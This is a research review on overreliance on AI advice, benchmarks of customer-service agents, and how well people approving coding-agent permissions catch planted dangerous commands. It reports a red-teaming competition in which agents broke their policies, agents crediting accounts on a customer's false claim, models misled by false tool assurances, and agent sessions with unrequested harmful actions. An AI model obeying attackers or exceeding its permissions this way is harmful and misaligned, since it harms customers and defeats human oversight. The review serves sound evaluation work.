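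In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested an agent that recommends changes to access policies, the rules for who can sign in to a company's systems and under what conditions. The 162 participants had to merge overlapping policies, find missing ones, plan the rollout of a new policy and add new users to existing ones. The agent helped most with finding missing policies, where the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.46 still means many errors, and the trial does not show how many came from accepting bad recommendations.

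| Trial | Participants | Gain in accuracy | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | 7% | 23% |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | 35% | 26% |
| Bono and Xu | 181 IT administrators | 35% | 30% |
| Bono and colleagues | 162 identity administrators | 48% | 43% |

The gains in the table are relative to the comparison group's score, and the tests differ, so the rows do not rank the products. None of these trials measured how often participants accepted wrong output. Bono and colleagues list potential overreliance among the things they did not measure.

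Participants liked the tools but misjudged how much time they saved. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the comparison group finished only 5 minutes later, partly because many in that group gave up. Copilot saved the IT administrators about 18 minutes at equal accuracy, but 42% of those who used it believed it had saved more than 30. An operator that asks its staff how much an assistant helps will probably get an overestimate.

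A gain in average accuracy can hide overreliance, because the average mixes cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong:

P(person right) = P(advice right) × P(person right | advice right) + P(advice wrong) × P(person right | advice wrong).

Suppose people working alone are right 70% of the time. When they get advice that is right 95% of the time, they decide correctly in 90% of the cases where the advice is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 87%, but their accuracy on the cases with wrong advice falls from 70% to 30%, and an attacker will try to create those cases. To detect this drop, a researcher has to measure accuracy on those cases separately.

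### Wrong verdicts on phishing emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomized trial of another Microsoft product, an agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious and explains each verdict. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each classified 25 real emails. Of these, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails marked as phishing at the front of the queue. Another 52 worked without the agent and received the emails in random order. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI had produced it.

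The agent made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono planted two in each queue: a phishing email marked "not malicious", with a plausible explanation, and a genuine email marked "malicious". Analysts who saw the verdicts were told that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95% of the time. The table shows how often these analysts reached the same conclusion as the agent, and how often analysts without the agent did.

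| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", and right | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", but wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", but wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts without the agent missed 17% of the phishing emails in the last row, while analysts who read the agent's false assurance that the emails were safe missed 46%. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison rests on about 26 mistakes among the 56 analysts who read the assurance and 9 among the 52 without the agent. A rough calculation puts the true increase between 12 and 46 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

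The same readiness to agree also reduced false alarms. Analysts without the agent wrongly flagged 35% of the genuine emails that the agent had correctly cleared, while analysts with it flagged only 14%. Any measure that reduces agreement with "not malicious" verdicts is likely to bring back some of those false alarms.

Under the rules of the trial, agreeing was a good strategy for an analyst who knew only how often the agent was right. She earned four points for identifying a phishing email and one for clearing a genuine email, and faster work earned more money. If a "not malicious" verdict was right 95% of the time, agreeing with it would earn her 0.95 points on average and disagreeing 0.2. In a company, accepting the verdict unchecked would be the better choice only if a missed phishing email cost less than 19 times as much as a false alarm. But the analysts also had the emails themselves,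 and their colleagues without the agent recognised 83% of these emails as phishing from the same material. Most of the additional misses therefore look like automation bias.

The order of the queue may have contributed. Analysts with the agent saw the planted phishing email late in the queue, among 19 genuine emails, and rare attacks are harder to spot. The group that received the same order without verdicts could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono reports these error rates only for the other two groups.

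For "malicious" verdicts, the trial found no significant difference between the groups, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the comparison group. Bono concludes that analysts with the agent did not simply approve these verdicts. The extra time supports this conclusion, but the test was too small to rule out an increase of up to about 25 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong "malicious" verdicts.

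The product already closes emails that the agent considers safe without showing them to anyone. Bono argues from the results that analysts who looked at these emails would mostly agree with the agent anyway. He estimates that this arrangement lets analysts find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute if the agent makes no mistakes. They find about three times as many if the agent catches only 80% of phishing emails, 80% of its alarms are right and a fifth of reported emails are malicious. Most of the gain comes from not having to read the emails that the agent closes.

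The figures can also be read less favourably. If the agent catches 80% of phishing emails, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, the team finds 70% under this arrangement, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups of this size there could still be a real difference. If analysts also read the emails marked safe, they would catch 54% of the phishing emails the agent missed, bringing the total to about 81%.

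That extra protection takes a lot of analysts' time. In Microsoft's live sample, about 12% of reported emails were malicious. At that rate, the agent would mark about 880 of every 1,000 reported emails as safe, including 24 phishing emails. Analysts who read all 880 would find about 13 of the 24. At two minutes per email, each one found would take more than two hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed email could do. It probably isn't if the email would only steal a newsletter password, but it may be if the email would lead to the finance department's accounts.

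### Underreliance and expertise

People also reject good advice, often in the same experiments. The phishing analysts overruled 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. In the emissions experiment, only 21% of participants handled one table correctly, because the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical accounting rule. The exam participants who rejected the model's answer did slightly worse than they would have by keeping it.

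Professional experience did not prevent overreliance in the phishing trial, where all participants were security analysts and about a third had worked in the field for more than three years. Bono does not break down the responses to wrong verdicts by experience, so more experienced analysts may have done better than less experienced ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not significantly better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise, and most of the participants knew little about the subjects. None of these experiments compares verified experts with novices on the same wrong advice.

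The experiments suggest that people miss errors for different reasons. Many participants in the exam and emissions experiments lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, and training might help people like them. The phishing analysts as a group had the knowledge, since analysts who saw no verdict caught most of the same emails. If analysts already know what to look for but stop looking once the model has called an email safe, a SOC that responds to missed attacks by teaching them more about phishing may not reduce the problem much.

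## Experiments on explanations, warnings and forced checks

If analysts stop looking for signs of phishing once a model calls an email safe, changing what the screen shows might make them look again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies of this kind into two groups. Some push people to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by making them decide before they see the model's advice. Others help people judge how reliable the model is by adding explanations or stating how certain the model is.

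A remedy clearly helps if people accept wrong advice less often and right advice just as often, so each experiment has to report both rates.

### Wording that admits uncertainty

One remedy is to have the model write "I'm not sure" when it may be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The phrase helps only if the model uses it more often for wrong answers than for right ones, because hedging at random lowers reliance on both.

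Ibrahim and colleagues cite several experiments in which signs of certainty changed how often people overrelied on AI. In one, from September 2023, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most also saw answers from Microsoft's search chatbot, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

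| Group | Same answer as the model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Model with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| Model with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No model | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. Within that group, a hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions the model got wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% on questions it got right. The hedges had these effects even though the researchers had not matched them closely to the model's mistakes.

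People without the model still did at least as well as everyone else, probably because about 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges. A model that was right more than half the time would do better in this comparison. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives an operator a commercial reason to leave them out.

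### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could expose a bad answer by showing the weak reasoning behind it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions. A supposed AI system called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

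| Answer came with | People accepted right answers | People accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Participants accepted many wrong answers even without an explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but most of that reduction disappeared when the answer also included an explanation.

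Whether explanations or sources are better depends on how often the model is right. With the rates in the table, sources alone lead to more correct decisions than explanations alone when the model is right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations alone do better, because they lead people to accept many more right answers and there are few wrong ones to accept.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When the model was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more often. Even those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers. All the links were real and relevant, whereas earlier research found that AI search engines often cite sources that do not support their statements.

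Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

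In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### Why explanations help in some experiments and not in others

In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance, which seems to conflict with these results. The results probably differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. Tracing a proposed path through a maze is much easier than finding the exit alone, but a reader can check a paragraph of facts about Brazil only if she already knows them or opens a source. The contradictory explanation was an exception, because she could find the mistake by comparing two numbers on the screen.

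The same distinction applies to explanations of security advice. If an assistant tells an employee that an email is safe because it came from the supplier's usual address, she can compare the two addresses in seconds. If it says instead that the tone matches normal business correspondence, the explanation may persuade her without helping her check the advice.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but seldom verify it. They gave high school graduates eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them with wrong answers from a model. Participants earned money for judging correctly whether each answer was right. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

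| Answer came with | People accepted right answers | People accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The two-sided explanation is promising because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that no other format they tested helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is too strong for groups of 25 people, in which a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Another group, which saw the full text the model wrote while working on the problem, judged 60% of answers correctly, the same share as the group that saw the two-sided explanation.

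### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions before chatbots became common. Some participants made their own decision first and could revise it after seeing the advice, others waited 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

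When the AI was wrong, people in the cognitive forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for people without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. On a stricter measure, which also required a choice of replacement, the fall in overreliance was not statistically significant.

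Across all questions, people with cognitive forcing found the right ingredient 57% of the time, almost the same as the 56% for those who saw the advice immediately. They did better when the suggestion was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation gives them about 67% accuracy on the right suggestions, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. The three versions of cognitive forcing produced similar results, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a delay.

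Cognitive forcing might help with phishing, because analysts can judge an email without the model. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts had a 46% miss rate when the agent had wrongly called an email safe, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. If they had recorded their own verdict before seeing the agent's, their miss rate might have fallen towards 17%. In daily work, however, this extra step would take up most of the time the agent saves.

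### Three remedies compared

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, so even the comparison group had a form of cognitive forcing.

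One group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability. For a third, the researchers removed the final answer from the advice, so participants had to work it out from the reasoning. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means people moved their estimate towards the advice by any amount, and "right" means the advice was better than their own estimate.

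| Advice | Logic: followed when right | Logic: followed when wrong | Jars: followed when right | Jars: followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Without final answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. The study used two questions of each type and made many comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to ignore a permanent disclaimer after a while.

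Highlighting lowered people's opinion of the advice, perhaps because it marks words the model found improbable, which are not always the words that are false. In the jar task, removing the final answer reduced overreliance the most, but people also stopped using much of the good advice, apparently because working out the answer took too much effort. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen well. An interface that only asks people whether they are sure is therefore unlikely to catch these mistakes.

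*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised trial of warnings about AI as a source. The warnings lowered people's general trust in AI, but the specific false statements they read influenced their reasoning as much as before.

### When a warning does more good than harm

A warning that lowers acceptance of both wrong and right advice helps overall when

An explanation, warning or forced check reduces expected loss when it prevents more loss from accepting wrong advice than it adds from rejecting right advice, that is, when P(wrong) × fall in acceptance of wrong advice × loss from accepting it > P(right) × fall in acceptance of right advice × loss from rejecting it.

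Highlighting on the logic questions lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, although the drop for right advice was not statistically significant. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, a warning with these effects helps only when the advice is right less than about 56% of the time.

Suppose a company puts such a warning on 1,000 emails that a model has marked safe, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are phishing. Employees would reject 9 more of the wrong verdicts (18% of 50) and 133 more of the right ones (14% of 950). The warning is worthwhile if a missed phishing email does more harm than about 15 false alarms. If 99% of the verdicts were right, a missed email would have to do more harm than 77 false alarms. A general warning therefore becomes harder to justify as the model improves.

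The company could put the warning only on the model's least certain verdicts. If the 100 least certain verdicts included 25 of the 50 phishing emails, the warning would catch about 4.5 of them and cause 10.5 false alarms, or just over two for each email caught. It would not help with the other 25, which would include any email an attacker had written to look safe to the model.

### Deliberate deception

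In these experiments, the remedies that worked mostly lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 20 percentage points. That can be worthwhile when mistakes are accidental and occasional, especially if acceptance of correct advice falls only slightly. Any reduction also helps against an attacker who can make the advice wrong every time, but the attacker may still succeed over several attempts. Highlighting cut acceptance from 56% to 38%, which would lower the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts from 91% to 76%.

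In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an AI agent set up to deceive them as if an attacker had compromised it. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. IT specialists were often more susceptible than others, which the researchers attribute to the specialists' focus on how the agent worked instead of what it produced.

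Security warnings often increased participants' trust, because they took a warning as a sign that the system was open about its risks. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and make checking easy. This design advice fits the evidence on effort, but it does not establish that such warnings would stop most attacks. Over 90% of the people who recognised the risk after the experiment said they would be more careful, but this does not show whether they would notice the next attack.

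Most of the remedies depend on text that an attacker may be able to influence. If attackers control what the model writes, they can have it leave out any statement of uncertainty, add a persuasive explanation and cite a page they wrote. Unintentional errors sometimes produce contradictions that a reader can spot, but an attacker has reason to remove them.

Having people decide before they see the model's answer avoids part of this problem, because the model can't influence their first judgement. They still need evidence that the attacker does not control. An analyst can look up where an email came from, but a support employee who has only the chat with an impostor is relying on the same convincing story as the model. Waiting 30 seconds before approving the reset won't help her identify who is typing, but a code sent to the phone on file might.

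## Tests of models that make the decision themselves

An operator may let the model apply the company's rules without a support employee, since an employee who sees only the chat has no better evidence than the model. The model then has to get the rules right, apply them correctly to every customer and keep to them when someone argues for an exception. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

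### Knowing the rules

Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions*, graded 1,244 answers to questions that ordinary people ask about security, such as how to recover a hacked account. GPT-4 answered all 900 questions, and LLaMA-3 and Gemini supplied the other 344 answers. The models did well on general questions but shared some errors, such as giving outdated password advice and recommending VPNs as protection against phishing. A VPN encrypts internet traffic but does not stop someone from typing a password into a fake page. Safety filters also blocked some harmless questions.

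These models are two years old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models. A model can also give good security advice and still misapply a company's rule to a particular customer.

### How a simulated customer service test works

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a family of tests in which a model has to apply a company's rules. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it at Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. Each test has a database of customers and orders or bookings, a written policy, and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see.

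In one script, a woman wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent talks to her, consults the policy and calls tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks the agent's messages for the required information. The agent passes only if it returned the bottle, changed nothing else and told her both amounts.

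This makes grading fast and objective, however the conversation went. But the program misses any violation that leaves no trace in the database. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. The program could also miss a skipped identity check, because an honest customer's order looks the same afterwards either way.

An agent can also follow a weak rule perfectly. The retail agent can look up a customer by email address, or by name and postcode. A stranger can often discover these details, so a perfect score would not show that the shop was safe from impostors.

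Agents can pass tests without using the policy much. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, the model's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, so most of its successes probably came from common sense. On airline tasks, which have less intuitive rules about baggage and refunds, the rate fell from 33% to 11%.

### Succeeding every time

A company's agent may handle the same request thousands of times, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

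pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials has a pass^1 of 75%. Three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 50%. Its pass^4 is zero.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each trial, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If eight customers made the same request, the agent would have about a 57% chance of getting at least one case wrong.

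Real agents' failures are spread less evenly across tasks than this. GPT-4o's 61% success rate on retail tasks would give a pass^8 of about 2% if every task were equally hard for it, but the measured figure was just under 25%. It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. This pattern helps an operator that can identify the requests on which the agent often fails and send them to staff.

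### Scores of newer models

Newer models do much better on the older tests. Claude Opus 4.6 leads two leaderboards for the second version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, on LLM Stats, a website that lists published scores. It scores 91.9% on *Tau2 Retail* and 99.3% on *Tau2 Telecom*. The table compares these results with those from the original tests and from newer banking tests.

| Test | Best model listed | Success in a single trial |
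|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% |
| τ-bench retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% |
| τ²-bench retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% |
| τ²-bench telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% |
| τ-Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 26% |
| τ³-Banking, latest scores | Qwen3.8 Max | 51% |

Some of the improvement may come from repairs to the tests. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Developers also run the tests differently. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a new model, describes using corrected airline answers and giving the simulated customer extra instructions in the other two domains.

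Agents with similar success rates can also differ in consistency. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the 26 airline tasks without known faults. The most consistent agent listed there succeeded 83.1% of the time and scored 0.77 for getting the same outcome in repeated runs. Another succeeded 80.8% of the time but scored 0.65 for consistency.

The banking tests are harder because the agent has to find the rules first. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) spread a fictional bank's products, rules and procedures over 698 documents, and described some of the agent's tools only in those documents. Even when given exactly the documents each task required, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded only 40% of the time, so finding the rules was not the only difficulty.

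The highest pass^4 without that help was 13.4%, from a version of GPT-5.2 that solved 13 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts. It succeeded in 24.7% of single trials.

The *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first (51.3%), just ahead of Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The best score has doubled if this test is comparable with the one from March, but the leading models still fail about half the tasks. The scores are averages, so they do not show how many tasks a model solves on every attempt.

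Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of the failures they analysed to agents trusting the customer too much. In one task, the bank's system showed that a disputed transaction was still under review. The customer then claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money, and many agents credited her account without checking. The 4% depends on how many scripts contain a false claim, so it does not estimate how often an agent would believe an impostor.

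Honest customers can also fail an identity check, especially by phone. Sierra found that voice agents do worse than text agents and that authentication is the main bottleneck. Once an agent mishears a name or email address, the rest of the request fails.

### Requests an agent should refuse

A support agent also has to turn some requests down. In Salesforce's *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on sales and service tasks in a simulated company database. The agents showed almost no awareness that some information was confidential. Specific instructions made them more aware but often worse at their ordinary tasks. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the whole request came in one message and about 35% when they had to ask for details over several turns.

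An operator can't assume that a model will keep information confidential without being told to, though current models may refuse more readily than those of early 2025. An operator who adds a confidentiality rule also has to test whether it makes the model worse at other work.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 tasks in simulated business software. An agent scores zero on any task in which it breaks a rule, however much of the work it finished. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without a violation in 41.6% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 in 28.3%. The remaining tasks include some that an agent left unfinished without breaking a rule, so each model's violation rate must be lower than its failure rate.

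*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings. None of the tests above included such attackers. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts led to a policy violation, such as giving unauthorised access to data. That is only about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying. When the researchers tested 19 models on a selection of the strongest attacks, nearly all of them violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

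More capable models were not consistently more resistant to attacks. If that still holds, switching to a model that scores higher on customer service tasks may give an operator little added protection. But the competition tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since had time to train newer models against such attacks.

### Reassurances and warnings from other software

An agent also relies on information from other programs, which may be wrong even when the user is honest. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this with models that look for security flaws in code. The models had to label functions, which are short sections of a program, as vulnerable or safe. The functions came in pairs, one with a known flaw and the other its corrected version. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 verdicts.

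In some conditions, the model also saw notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The notes listed risky operations and the checks that protected them. Liu and Gao compared six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the part of the code that the correction changed
- only true notes about other parts
- a false assurance, which claimed that a missing check was present
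- a false alarm, which claimed that an existing check was missing

The model could refute the false notes by reading the function. The researchers compared false notes with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a false note from the effect of having a note at all. The table shows the results for three configurations.

| Model | Flaws found with true notes | Flaws found with a false assurance | Corrected code cleared with true notes | Corrected code cleared with a false alarm |
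|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss more flaws, but false alarms made it more accurate. An alarm seems to have directed it to the relevant operation, where it found the supposedly missing check. False assurances appeared not to affect the other two models in the table, but those models labelled most functions vulnerable anyway, so the assurances could have little effect on their answers. On a later set of functions, qwen-plus found 78% of the flaws with false assurances and 89% with true notes.

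Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two configurations tested, an increase that could be due to chance.

Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance and tested seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. Across the seven models, false assurances moved verdicts an average of 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

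The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers when the note was a false alarm, but in only 28% when it was a false assurance. Yet when the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could apparently recognise most false assurances but often did not verify them. Part of the difference may be that assurances are harder to refute, because refuting an alarm requires finding one check, while refuting an assurance requires establishing that no such check exists. When asked to verify warnings, the model was also too sceptical and wrongly rejected 45% of the true ones.

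False assurances, but not false warnings, clearly misled the analysts in Bono's phishing trial too.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help the models. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat found 82% of the flaws despite the false assurances, up from 64%. On new functions, the same change raised the rate only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note made no difference, even when the line contradicted the note. Asking the model for a verdict before it saw the notes, a form of cognitive forcing, also did little against false assurances.

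A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then audited the function with a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found when given false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy with true notes. For qwen-plus, the share rose from 78% to 84%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

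The study tested models from four Chinese developers, mostly without extended reasoning, on short functions and notes written for the experiment. Its results may not apply to other models or to customer service. But a support agent that reads "identity verified" in a customer's record receives the same kind of reassurance, and may have no evidence to check it against, whereas the models in the study had the code.

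### What simulated customers and fixed attacks leave out

Simulated customers usually follow their scripts. Shi and colleagues had people review 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that could cause a correct agent to fail. But they acknowledge that the simulation omits much of human behavior, including vague requests, local expressions and differences in expertise. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human customers with simulated ones on 165 airline and retail tasks.

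The customers in these tests are fluent and cooperative, which probably makes the tests easier than real support work. A more important limitation for security is that the customers' scripts seldom give them a reason to deceive the agent. A real impostor may return the next day with a different story, or with details about the account owner found elsewhere.

A fixed collection of attacks contains real attempts at deception, but the attacks do not adapt when a developer changes the model. If the developer trains the model to resist those attacks, its score can improve much more than its resistance to new ones. Artificial Analysis keeps the AutomationBench-AA tasks private, which makes it harder to train for the test, but the tasks still do not adapt. A public competition comes closer to testing a model against adaptive attackers, because participants can learn from each refusal. But they attack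 for prizes under the organisers' rules, and their success rate depends on who takes part.

Newer models have become better at serving honest customers. If Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on 92% of retail tasks, it should complete at least half of the tasks eight times in a row, compared with a quarter for GPT-4o in 2024. There is less evidence about attacks, and it does not show a comparable improvement.

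## Usage records, interviews and surveys

Software companies' agents record when a user approves, refuses or interrupts an action. These records give some information about how closely real people supervise a model once it is part of their job, which tests with simulated customers can't provide. Interviews and surveys add what people think of the models, which often doesn't match how they use them.

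### Approval rates in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's language-model agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked for permission by default before doing so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share at 97%. Both articles promote a feature that replaces most of these requests with automated checks, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses of manual approval.

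A 97% approval rate can result from either careful or careless review. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. Users who refuse all of those, plus 2% of the safe ones because they want something done differently, approve 97% overall. Users who pay no attention and refuse 3% of requests at random have the same approval rate, but they approve nearly every dangerous request. The rate alone would prove a problem only if dangerous requests were more common than refusals. For example, if 5% of requests were dangerous, users who refused 3% of all requests must have approved at least two in every five dangerous ones.

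Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but argues that many users approve them by reflex. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which shows that they can push back when they read something closely. However, people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, but she has little reason to object to a request to list the files in a folder.

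The 97% also excludes requests that users have turned off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of all users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). These users have accepted a class of actions in advance, as an operator does when it gives a support agent a tool. That may be reasonable on an isolated test machine and reckless on one that can reach customers' data, but the percentages don't separate the two cases.

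### Planted dangerous commands

Researchers can't measure whether people notice dangerous requests without knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

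Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop fits what psychologists know about complacency. But testers who click quickly also get through more requests, which could explain part of the drop unless the vendor chose the position of the command at random.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code or customers of their own to protect. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong. Programmers working on their employer's systems have more to lose and might refuse more often. The 13.6% figure is therefore better evidence that routine approval can fail badly than of how often it fails at work.

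Even a poor catch rate would be hard to see in everyday records. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, someone who answered 100 requests a day would approve a dangerous command about once every 12 working days, and their overall approval rate could still be 97%.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions by having a model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated checks. Users chose their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

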